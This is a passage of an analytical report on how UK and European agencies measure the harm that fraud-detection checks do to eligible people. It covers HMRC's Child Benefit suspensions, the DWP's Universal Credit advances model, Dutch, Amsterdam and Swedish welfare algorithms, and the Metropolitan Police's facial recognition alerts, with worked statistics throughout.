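The other 39%, or 1,411 claimants, were entitled to the money and went without it while HMRC checked. HMRC had the figures to see this, and had listed claimants' experience of the process among the things the pilot should investigate. But it monitored the number of matches, the number of suspected frauds, the losses prevented and confirmed fraud as a share of cases opened. It told the auditors that the high share of ineligible claims confirmed its reasons for suspending payments immediately, using the final outcomes of one group to justify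 an interim measure applied to everyone.

The early results also made the pilot look better than it was. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) put the number of eligible claimants at only 933 and the savings at £17 million. By the time of the audit, the number had risen by 478. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, which would explain most of the increase. Tomlinson also assured Parliament that HMRC had ended no awards without first trying to contact the claimant, but this assurance covered only terminations. When HMRC suspended payments, it first contacted claimants in the letter telling them that the money had stopped.

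### What changed in the rollout

HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it thought the check needed too much judgement for temporary staff. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time. Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC had left the check out "inadvertently". The National Audit Office found that a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff had decided on the change in May 2025 without a formal risk assessment.

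The same workshop approved a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. Some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC wanted more information about them. The letter therefore grew from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions, and nobody tested it on claimants.

The period covered by the match also grew from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun because the share of claimants that matched looked much the same as before. The longer period led to parents being flagged for absences that had ended before the child was born.

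| Result by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Cleared in another way | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 |

The missing payroll check accounts for less than half of the wrongful suspensions, although it became the standard explanation for what went wrong. Doing the check first would have spared the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC later reinstated automatically. The other 8,829 claimants, 62% of those cleared, would apparently have lost their payments anyway. Excluding the payroll cases and the undecided ones, 49% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended in the rollout were eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot.

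The payroll check in the rollout was simplified, and a full one might have caught some of the 8,829. From late October, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. HMRC thinks this explains why it found a smaller share ineligible, and the auditors agree that it probably made it easier to pass. But even a perfect payroll check would not help self-employed parents or those living on benefits, who make up most of the cases according to The Detail.

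The overall rate also hides a group for whom the match hardly worked. HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland and confirmed that 744 (90%) of those claimants were eligible. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing in January, an HMRC director general said that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. Pilots will often be too small to reveal problems affecting a minority group. An error rate for each nation of the UK, updated weekly during the rollout, would have been more likely to reveal this one.

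### The records HMRC lacked

During the rollout, HMRC monitored the number of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses prevented. It had no metric or target for claimants' experience. It counted phone calls, and it could track appeals and complaints, but only across all its Child Benefit compliance work.

The auditors asked how long it had taken to reinstate payments. HMRC could not give an average because it opened and closed cases on a rolling basis and had no data on the time to reinstatement. Survival curves can handle rolling start dates, so the obstacle was the missing data on when each payment resumed.

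HMRC also could not tell the auditors how many people had received the 14-page letter, though it believed most had. In another written answer, *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026) conceded that HMRC could not fully separate the people it had cleared through payroll records from those who had sent in evidence. The distinction matters because HMRC already held the information that would have cleared the payroll group.

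The missing durations can be roughly estimated from a table that HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), sent to the Treasury Committee in September. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible. It had confirmed only 2,500 of them by the end of October 2025, 10,800 by the end of November and 12,800 by the end of December. About 1,600 entitled families therefore still had no favourable decision at the end of the year, some two months or more after HMRC had stopped their money. Around 700 still had none at the end of February.

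For a family with one child, nine weeks of Child Benefit comes to £243 at the 2026–27 rate. HMRC paid the arrears once it had confirmed eligibility, so most of this money was delayed, not permanently lost. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the dates used, because HMRC restored some payments before finishing an enquiry and may have taken longer to pay others after the decision.

### Why the number of wrongly suspended families kept changing

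HMRC's first figure for eligible claimants, for the end of October 2025, was 3,673, or 15% of those whose payments it had suspended. The figure was 14,994 a month later and 17,048, or 72%, by the end of December. It then fell to 13,700. The table compares these figures with those in Marks's September letter, which are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| End of month | Eligible, as first published | Eligible, restated | Ineligible, restated | Open, restated | Ineligible share of closed cases |
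|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| April | 14,156 | 14,100 | 9,500 | 100 | 40% |
| July (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

Much of the rise in the share of parents found ineligible comes from the order in which HMRC closed cases. HMRC could quickly clear people who phoned or had a payroll record, and it cleared thousands of them in November. It left until last the people who had not replied, and found most of them ineligible in January and February. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, published between those two periods, reported that HMRC had found only 4.3% of the parents to be claiming wrongly. That was correct at the time, but 7,781 cases were still open. At the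 January hearing, Marks correctly predicted that the share would probably settle between 30% and 50%.

HMRC had also made recording errors. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises Marks's letter announcing the revision, explains that the earlier data wrongly included cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened. The correction removed about 4,200 people from the eligible total for December and added roughly the same number to the open cases. Marks presented this as good news because HMRC had "under-estimated the effectiveness of our compliance activity". It also meant that around 10,000 enquiries had been open at the new year, although HMRC had told Parliament there were about 5,600.

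The number of ineligible claimants has fallen slowly since March as people win reconsiderations. For April, the National Audit Office counted 9,010 ineligible claimants and HMRC counted about 9,500. The counts differ because HMRC reopened the cases of 507 people it had first found ineligible. The National Audit Office classed those cases as undecided, while HMRC seems to have still counted them as ineligible.

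Superseded figures continued to appear in official publications. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), a call for evidence open until July, still said that HMRC had reinstated over 70% of the initial cases. A National Audit Office press release said that "over 8000" eligible people had been suspended, which seems to omit the 5,327 cleared by payroll checks. The release's own notes put the eligible share at 59% of 23,794, or about 14,000.

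### Who counts as ineligible

The ineligible group includes families who emigrated and kept claiming, deliberately or by oversight. It may also include people who live in the UK and did not answer a letter. At the January hearing, Marks said the claimants in the 5,600 cases then open had not responded to phone calls or letters, and that HMRC therefore deemed them to have left the country. Between the end of December and the end of February, the ineligible total rose by 8,600. The published figures do not separate claims that HMRC ended on evidence from claims it ended because the claimant did not reply.

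Failure to reply is reasonable evidence that a family has emigrated, since a family living abroad will not be opening letters at its old address and has little to gain from replying. But a parent still in the UK may also fail to reply, whether because they moved across town and missed the letter, gave up at question 40, or couldn't get a doctor's summary in time. When HMRC consulted advice organisations about its redesigned letters, one warned that a month to reply was tight because its post could take weeks to arrive.

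Reconsiderations correct some of these mistakes, as they did in the pilot. But anyone who missed the first letter could easily have missed the second too, and would then still be counted as a successful detection.

The eligible group will contain errors in the other direction, since some people who confirmed their residence by phone had presumably left the country. Rechecking a random sample of both groups would show how large these errors are, if it included visits or calls to people who never replied.

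### Complaints and compensation

HMRC pointed out to the auditors that complaints had stayed low and that it had paid little compensation. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of £63 each. About one in 280 of the claimants whose eligibility HMRC had confirmed received compensation.

Both indicators depend largely on claimants complaining. HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and it told the auditors that complaints were a main factor in whether it paid. A claimant who never complained was therefore unlikely to get anything, however long she had waited. The complaints figure also covered all Child Benefit compliance work, so an increase caused by this scheme could have gone unnoticed.

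HMRC is now known to have been stopping the payments of thousands of entitled people every week in the autumn of 2025. Complaints did not increase, so an organisation monitoring only complaints would have seen nothing unusual. However, phone calls rose. In the week of 22 September, HMRC handled calls equal to 8% of its open enquiries. The next week it was 13%, and by early November the weekly figure was 19%. HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act, as calls increased and journalists and MPs began asking questions.

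HMRC did not stop the scheme quickly even after the calls. It opened more than 14,000 further enquiries with immediate suspensions after the week in which the rate jumped to 13%. The significance of that jump is easier to see in hindsight, since the rate had briefly reached 10% in August, when there were only a few hundred enquiries, and HMRC had expected more calls as the scheme expanded.

Calls are a crude measure of harm. HMRC handled over 22,500 of them between August and February, nearly one for each suspended claimant, but some people will have phoned several times and others never. From late October HMRC was also inviting people to phone, because a call could restore their payments. The low number of complaints is some evidence that harm was limited. Backdated payments repaired much of the damage, and many families may have found the episode merely annoying. Others told reporters about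 sudden losses of income, demands for repayment and the stress of proving where they lived. Complaint and compensation figures cannot show how many families were in each position, because most people who borrow money for a few weeks and then get their arrears have little reason to do more paperwork.

### The savings and the redesigned scheme

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. It had expected to save £128 million in the first year by finding about 20,000 ineligible claims, but it found fewer than half that number. The estimate is roughly £6,300 per ineligible claim, or more than two and a half years of payments for a family with two children, so it presumably includes payments that HMRC thinks it would otherwise have kept making. Because the savings depend on the number of claims judged ineligible, if an entitled family lost its benefit by not replying,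 that would count as a saving. HMRC has not yet published the cost of repairing the rollout.

There is still a case for the scheme, because it would save £48 million even if a fifth of the findings of ineligibility were wrong and the savings fell in proportion. HMRC also argues that the obvious alternative is to make every family reconfirm its eligibility regularly, which would burden millions of people to find a few thousand. In a statement reproduced in Revenuebenefits' *hmrc child benefit checks*, HMRC said that only 0.34% of claimants had their payments suspended. That is a fair reply to the objection that the scheme is too broad, but it does not help to justify the suspensions, because HMRC could have sent the same letters to the same people and kept paying them while it waited for answers.

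In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends their payments. If it does suspend them, claimants have another month before it makes a decision. HMRC again checks payroll records first. The match with Home Office travel data includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains, and HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. The initial form has at most 18 questions, and since April claimants have been able to upload their evidence online. HMRC started with 50 cases a week and phoned claimants to check whether they understood the letters.

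By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the 39% in the first rollout. The comparison is premature, since about 84% of the new cases were still open, and in the first rollout the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% to 41% in three months. The share is also less useful to an auditor for measuring harm than it was, because an eligible family that answers promptly should now keep its payments throughout. A better measure is the number of people HMRC suspends and later clears, which Marks's letter does not include.

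He expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government forecast. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is discussing with the Home Office whether to search a longer period of travel data, this time with a safeguard for absences that predate the claim. HMRC has also shared its experience with the Department for Work and Pensions, which is considering using the same records for other benefits.

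The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC's metrics, targets and data allow it to monitor customer experience alongside compliance effectiveness, and Marks has accepted all its recommendations. The wording lets HMRC choose what it measures, so a satisfaction survey might be enough to comply. To answer the questions it could not answer in 2026, HMRC would have to record the dates each payment stopped and resumed, and whether each claim ended because of evidence or because nobody replied.

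## Welfare fraud models and the people they flag who turn out to be eligible

HMRC's software compared two sets of records. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, also uses machine learning. It uses its best-documented model to look for fraud in advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income. New claimants normally wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who can't manage until then can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive. In 2024–25 the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

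The advances are an obvious target for fraud because the DWP pays them before it knows much about the claimant. It once required everyone to attend an appointment first. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top civil servant to MPs, reports that after the DWP let people apply online, it received around 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth an estimated £100 million to £150 million. The model is one of several controls that followed. If the alternative is an appointment for every applicant, a model that picks out a few spares most people some trouble.

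### How the model works

The model is a classifier that learns from past requests and their outcomes to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the DWP has used it since May 2022. If a request scores above a set threshold, the system pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker, who approves or declines it. The caseworkers' decisions, including any wrong ones, then become training data for the model.

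Caseworkers do not see the score, and nobody tells them the model made the referral. They also receive some randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. These two precautions make it harder for caseworkers to assume a case is suspicious because a computer picked it. The random cases also show how much fraud the model misses and provide a control group for judging it.

*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment the DWP published in July 2025, reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective as the control group at finding fraud. The DWP says, confusingly, that the control group combined random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". It must have weighted the sample to resemble all requests, or taken the same percentage of each kind, because an unweighted half-and-half mixture could not produce a figure of 2.9. If caseworkers decline a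 share *h* of the high-risk requests and *l* of the low-risk ones, they will decline (*h* + *l*)/2 of such a mixture. The model's advantage is then 2*h*/(*h* + *l*), which cannot exceed 2 even if every low-risk request is honest.

Even a properly calculated ratio of 2.9 does not show what share of the people flagged were cleared. The ratio would be 2.9 if caseworkers declined 58% of the model's referrals and 20% of a random sample, but also if they declined 2.9% and 1%. In the second case, about 97 of every 100 people the model flagged would be cleared. Publishing the two percentages would show the actual share. It would also help because, as Schofield acknowledges, the DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent.

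The control group cannot show whether the caseworkers are right, because the same staff judge both kinds of referral. If they tend to decline honest people who struggle to produce documents, they will do so in both groups. The DWP checks a sample of low-risk requests for missed fraud, but its assessment does not describe a similar check for honest people whose requests were declined.

### The two published ratios

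The DWP compared groups of claimants using two measures. "Risking disparity" compares how often the model refers requests from each group, and "outcome disparity" compares how often those referrals are correct. A referral counts as correct if the caseworker declines to pay.

The assessment also describes these requests as confirmed to be fraudulent, but a declined request is not always fraudulent. A claimant can ask again after a refusal and may succeed. The analysis includes only one randomly chosen request per claimant, so someone whom one caseworker refused and another later approved could appear in it only as a correct referral.

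Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and their referrals were 0.97 times as likely to end in refusal. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. The model was therefore right far less often about the older claimants it flagged.

The DWP could not make the same comparison for race, sex or disability. Claimants can skip the questions about these, and too few of those referred had answered to meet the department's minimum response rate of 70%. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that it could analyse, because it has claimants' dates of birth. The threshold guards against misleading results, but an unequal burden on disabled claimants, for example, could continue without anyone measuring it. Trendall (2026), in *What is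 the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

### The chance of being flagged and then approved

An honest applicant might most want to know how likely the model is to delay a request that a caseworker will later approve. Neither ratio measures this, but readers could calculate it from the published ratios if they also knew what share of the comparison group's referrals caseworkers decline.

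Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers decline 25 of those (25%) and approve the other 75. The model refers 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65. Caseworkers decline 14.5% of these (0.58 times 25%), or about 41, and approve the other 239. The older applicants are therefore 3.19 times as likely as the younger ones to be referred and then approved.

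In general, let *R* be the ratio of referrals, *c* the ratio of correct referrals and *p* the share of the comparison group's referrals that caseworkers decline. If the model refers a share *r* of the comparison group's requests, *r*(1 − *p*) of that group's requests are referred and then approved. For the other group the share is *Rr*(1 − *cp*). Dividing the second by the first gives

*R*(1 − *cp*)/(1 − *p*).

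If *c* is at most 1, then 1 − *cp* is at least 1 − *p*, so the result is at least *R*. For claimants aged 55 to 65, the result is therefore at least 2.80, whatever the value of *p*. For non-UK nationals, it is close to 2.27 unless *p* is very high. Their *c* of 0.97 is not statistically distinguishable from 1, so the small increase above 2.27 deserves little weight.

| Group, and whom the DWP compared it with | *R* | *c* | Flagged and approved, if *p* is 10% | If *p* is 25% | If *p* is 50% |
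|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 3.98 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

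The table leaves out claimants aged 66 and over. The model was 49.24 times as likely to refer someone in this group as someone aged 35 to 44, and referrals of the older group were 0.23 times as likely to be correct. The DWP advises caution because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data. The group is also unusual, since people of that age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit.

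The extreme ratio does, however, mean that the model can have referred only a small share of requests from younger applicants. Even if it referred every request from people over 65, it can have referred at most one in 49.24, or 2.0%, of those from people aged 35 to 44. For people aged 55 to 65, the maximum is 2.80 times that, or 5.7%. This supports the DWP's argument that the model refers only a minority of applicants.

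The table also raises doubts about how the DWP decides whether a result is good. The DWP looks for consistency, meaning that both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, because it reasons that a model should refer more requests from a group in which it finds more fraud. But this test doesn't consider the size of the ratios. Couples pass because both of their ratios are low, at 0.83 and 0.24. The model refers couples almost as often as single people, but multiplying the two ratios shows that it produces only a fifth as many refusals. If caseworkers decline more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals, couples are more likely than single people to be flagged and then approved. Claimants aged 16 to 24 also pass, yet they are more likely than the comparison group to be flagged and then approved unless *p* is above about 66%.

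The model fails the DWP's test for non-UK nationals, although it is about as accurate for them as for UK nationals, so comparing hit rates would show no problem. Gaebler and Goel proposed a combined test for police searches, which requires both a higher search rate and a lower hit rate. That test is inconclusive for nationality but suggests that the model flags people aged 45 and over on weaker evidence. These results all depend on the caseworkers' decisions being right.

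### The median delay

The DWP deserves credit for publishing how long people waited, which HMRC could not do for Child Benefit. The median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and a caseworker approved, one day for requests that other fraud controls picked out, and zero days for requests that no fraud control picked out.

This is good evidence that the usual burden is small, but it doesn't rule out long waits for some people. Suppose that caseworkers approve 100 referred requests, 60 after one day, 25 after three days and 15 after three weeks. The median is one day and the mean is 4.5 days, but 15 people who said they needed money for bills have waited for most of the period before their first regular payment. The actual distribution could be much better, and the DWP could show that by also publishing the 90th and 99th percentiles.

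The median also covers only requests that caseworkers approved, so it excludes honest people whom a caseworker turned down, and probably those who gave up when asked for more evidence. The DWP does not break it down by age or nationality, so it cannot show whether older applicants, who are flagged more often, also wait longer. A delay in days does not measure effort. The National Audit Office points out that referred claimants must find and provide additional evidence, and that this burden falls disproportionately on the groups the model refers too often.

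### Seven thousand refusals

Schofield also wrote in the December 2025 letter that caseworkers had declined around 7,000 requests referred by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. The National Audit Office puts the saving at £4.4 million, or about £630 per refusal, which is close to the average advance. The DWP has no estimate of what the model cost because it can't separate this from its other spending on data analysis.

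Schofield added that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly. Even if true, that is not evidence that this particular control works. Trendall quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a charity, who questions whether the tool is proportionate given the small savings.

Whether it is proportionate depends partly on how many of the people the model flagged were then approved. If caseworkers declined half of its referrals, they approved 7,000. If they declined a quarter, they approved 21,000, and if they declined a tenth, they approved 63,000.

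The control group allows a rough estimate of how many referred requests were approved. The DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to at most £60 million in 2024–25, or 7.5% of their value. If caseworkers would have declined 7.5% of randomly chosen requests, a model 2.9 times as effective as random selection would see about 22% of its referrals declined. The 7,000 refusals would then imply about 25,000 approvals. That number would be higher if fraud was rarer, and lower if fraud was more common among requests than among payments. The latter is likely because the £60 million excludes whatever the DWP blocked before payment.

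Most of these people probably waited only a day, so even 25,000 cases might be acceptable, though £5 million over three years is not a large benefit to weigh against them. The number of cases is a guess because the DWP has withheld the figure that would replace it. The DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, omits the frequency and scale of the model's use under a legal exemption meant to protect the prevention of crime. Preventing crime is a reasonable ground for hiding which details of a claim raise its score, but a weaker one for hiding how often caseworkers approve a referral, because a fraudster who knew that number would still not know how to avoid being referred.

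### What the DWP has disclosed since

In July 2025 the DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Trendall reported in April 2026 that the department would describe the changes in an effectiveness assessment later in the year. The DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) concerns that assessment. The letter is dated 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September. An auditor should look there first for *p*, because knowing *p* would give each row of the table above one answer instead of three.

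In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion the DWP had upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives none of these figures and states that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is accurate if "investigation" means work by the fraud teams, since the advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review. The distinction will matter less to an applicant whose payment has stopped. A request for these figures would need to cover referrals for any kind of human review.

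The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model in August after the DWP showed it confidential information and assured it that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). But a model can flag one nationality more often without using nationality, if it relies on details that are more common in that group's claims. The ratio of 2.27 describes what happened, whatever the inputs were, but it covers all non-UK nationals, so the ratio for EU citizens alone could be quite different.

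### Reviews of claims already in payment

The advances model affects far fewer people than Targeted Case Reviews, in which DWP staff and contractors check existing Universal Credit claims. The DWP selects most of these claims using simple rules and some at random. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence, and an agent then interviews them by phone. Those who miss the deadline may have their payments suspended.

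Reviewers completed 924,000 of these checks in 2024–25 and found errors in about 20%, so roughly 740,000 checks found none. Some of the errors were underpayments, so a check can also help the claimant.

The DWP's main measure of success is the money it saves. According to the National Audit Office, the department also tracks the number of reviews, the number each agent completes per day and the hit rate. The NAO's list of these measures does not include suspensions or the time claimants spend on a review. The savings estimate includes claims that people are thought to have closed because the DWP had started looking into them. As with HMRC's estimate, that could include entitled people who gave up on the paperwork.

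It isn't clear how well the rules work. The 20% hit rate is below the 24% the DWP found in a random sample for its annual fraud statistics, which suggests that choosing claims at random would have been better. The DWP replies that the annual exercise counts errors as small as 10p, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. In its equality analysis, it estimates the gain from targeting at around 12 percentage points. The DWP could resolve this by publishing separate hit rates for the targeted and random reviews within the programme, using one definition of error.

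IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing an AI model to choose which claims to review. Staff will still make all the decisions. A better model could spare hundreds of thousands of people a pointless review each year, but only if the DWP then carries out fewer reviews. If it carries out the same number with a higher hit rate, savings will rise and somewhat fewer people will be reviewed and then cleared.

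The DWP's automated system for choosing which housing benefit claims local councils should review performed much worse in use than in its pilot. In the pilot, nearly two-thirds of the claims it rated high-risk were incorrect. Once the system was in use, about two-thirds of the claims it flagged over three years were correct, and more than 200,000 people were reviewed unnecessarily, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian reported in 2024. The endpoint was the number of incorrect awards, so it did not measure the paperwork and worry that reviews caused people whose claims were correct. Universal Credit has since replaced housing benefit for most people of working age.

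### The Netherlands and Sweden

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal of the 2010s did far more damage. The tax authority used a model to score applications, with non-Dutch nationality as one of the risk factors, and passed the highest-scoring ones to an official. As in the UK, a human made the decision. Amnesty International later criticised the authority for not telling officials why the model had picked a case. Hiding the score from reviewers has the same problem, because a reviewer who doesn't know why a case was referred may not know what would clear it.

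Much of the harm came from outside the model. Fraud teams pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the authority read the law as requiring families to repay a full year's benefit over small mistakes. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised it for stopping the benefits of more than 200 families before establishing any wrongdoing, and for then making them wait for a decision. The authority counted the money it stopped or reclaimed, but not the months families went without support. It also counted thousands of wrongful demands as recovered public money, so its figures included these terminal outcomes as gains rather than harms.

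The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority for its use of nationality data, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The basic compensation is €30,000 per family, many times what an early check of the suspended cases would have cost.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for deciding which applications for social assistance needed a closer look. Unlike the agencies above, the city made the rate at which people were flagged without good reason a central measure, and compared it across groups. An early version wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch more often than those who were. The developers adjusted the training data, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications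 that needed investigation. The city abandoned it. Measuring wrong flags revealed a problem that counting rejected applications would have missed, but it doesn't show how long or intrusive an investigation is.

The DWP looks to Denmark for inspiration, and told the National Audit Office that the country has around 100 machine learning models to help tackle fraud, built on shared data standards. The number of models is evidence of technical capacity, but it does not indicate how many people entitled to benefits the models flag.

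Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child. It also investigated some parents at random, which provided a control group. In 2024 journalists from Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed 2017 records of both groups and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a university degree. The agency's endpoint was the number of incorrect claims it found, which left out payment delays for parents who had claimed correctly. The journalists could identify those parents only because the records included investigations that had found nothing.

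## Police stops after a facial recognition alert

A police officer who stops someone in the street, checks their identity and lets them go may leave no record, whereas a benefits agency that suspends a payment at least has accounts showing that the money stopped. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) makes such stops after using live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by and alerts officers to possible matches with people they are looking for. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that the Met deployed it 231 times in 2025, up from 23 two years earlier. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology.

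### From watchlist to identity check

Before each deployment, the Met compiles a watchlist of photographs. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the Met's policy (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), it can include suspects and people who have failed to appear in court. It can also include people under a court order or other restrictions, such as registered sex offenders, even if the police have no reason to think they have broken those restrictions. The watchlists had about 17,000 faces in January 2026 and about 18,500 by October.

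Software converts each watchlist photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It does the same for everyone who walks past the cameras and scores how similar each new template is to those from the watchlist. If the score exceeds a threshold, officers receive an alert. The Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024. With a higher threshold, the software produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the police want. If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template immediately.

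An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but the "general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person. An alert is also not enough by itself to justify an arrest, a search or detention. Officers usually have to find out more first, for example by asking for identification or checking the Police National Computer. The encounter ends with an arrest, some other action or the person walking away.

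In retrospective facial recognition, investigators take a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and search a database for the same face. They may do this weeks after the crime, so a mistake can lead to an arrest at someone's home, whereas a mistake in a live system usually leads to a stop in the street. The Metropolitan Police has also announced a six-month trial of a third kind, which officers can use to identify a person they are already dealing with.

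### Two false alert rates

The Met's first annual report on live facial recognition covers 11 September 2024 to 10 September 2025.

| | Number | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | 100% | – |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 0.066% | 100% |
| False alerts | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Arrests | 962 | 0.031% | 46.3% |
| Alerts left over | 1,105 | 0.035% | 53.2% |

The last row assumes that each arrest followed one alert and that none followed a false alert.

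The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes a false alert rate of 0.0003% as exceptionally low. The figure is correct and follows the national definition, which divides false alerts by the number of people who pass the cameras. But an officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert, which was 0.48%, about 1,500 times higher. That is still a good result, since only about one alert in 200 was for the wrong person.

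The two rates can differ by much more. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). False alerts were again 0.0003% of faces scanned, but they were 100% of alerts.

The national benchmark is too lenient to reveal a problem on this scale. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, suggests that false alerts should be at most 0.1% of faces in most situations. That limit would have allowed the Met 3,147 false alerts in the year, more than its total number of alerts. The other two metrics are the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises and the time it takes to produce an alert. None of the three metrics covers how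 many people officers stop or for how long.

The Met's false alert rate has fallen. Holgate and Farbey report that between January and 10 September 2024, one face in 33,435 set off a false alert, and 2.1% of alerts were false. In the following year, about one face in 315,000 set off a false alert. The higher threshold probably explains much of the drop.

### The other 1,105 alerts

The announcement gives the outcome of the arrests and the false alerts but not of the remaining 1,105 alerts. It does report that officers at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their court-imposed conditions. The other 27 were apparently complying. Many people will think these stops were reasonable, but the results should still include them.

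The Metropolitan Police's public deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), is more informative because it has separate columns for arrests, other outcomes and "no action". Adding up its 295 deployments from January to 16 October gives the following totals.

| Outcome, January to 16 October 2026 | Alerts | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 1,496 | 52.0% |
| Other | 312 | 10.8% |
| No action | 1,051 | 36.5% |
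| No outcome given | 19 | 0.7% |
| Total | 2,878 | 100% |

Seventeen of the 2,878 alerts were false. For every false alert there were therefore about 60 correct ones that ended in no action.

The log doesn't define "no action", which could mean that officers stopped someone and let them go, or that they never reached the person. The Met's classification of its alerts suggests that most "no action" alerts led to stops. Under the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), an alert is a "confirmed true alert" only after an officer has engaged with the person and confirmed that they are the person in the watchlist photograph. All but about 80 of the 2,878 alerts in the log are in this class. Even if the other 80 all ended in no action, officers must have spoken to correctly identified people and taken no action more than 950 times.

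This depends on the Met using "confirmed" in the College's sense. It may use the word more loosely, because it also puts all 17 false alerts in a "confirmed" column, and the year before, officers did not stop four of the ten people with false alerts.

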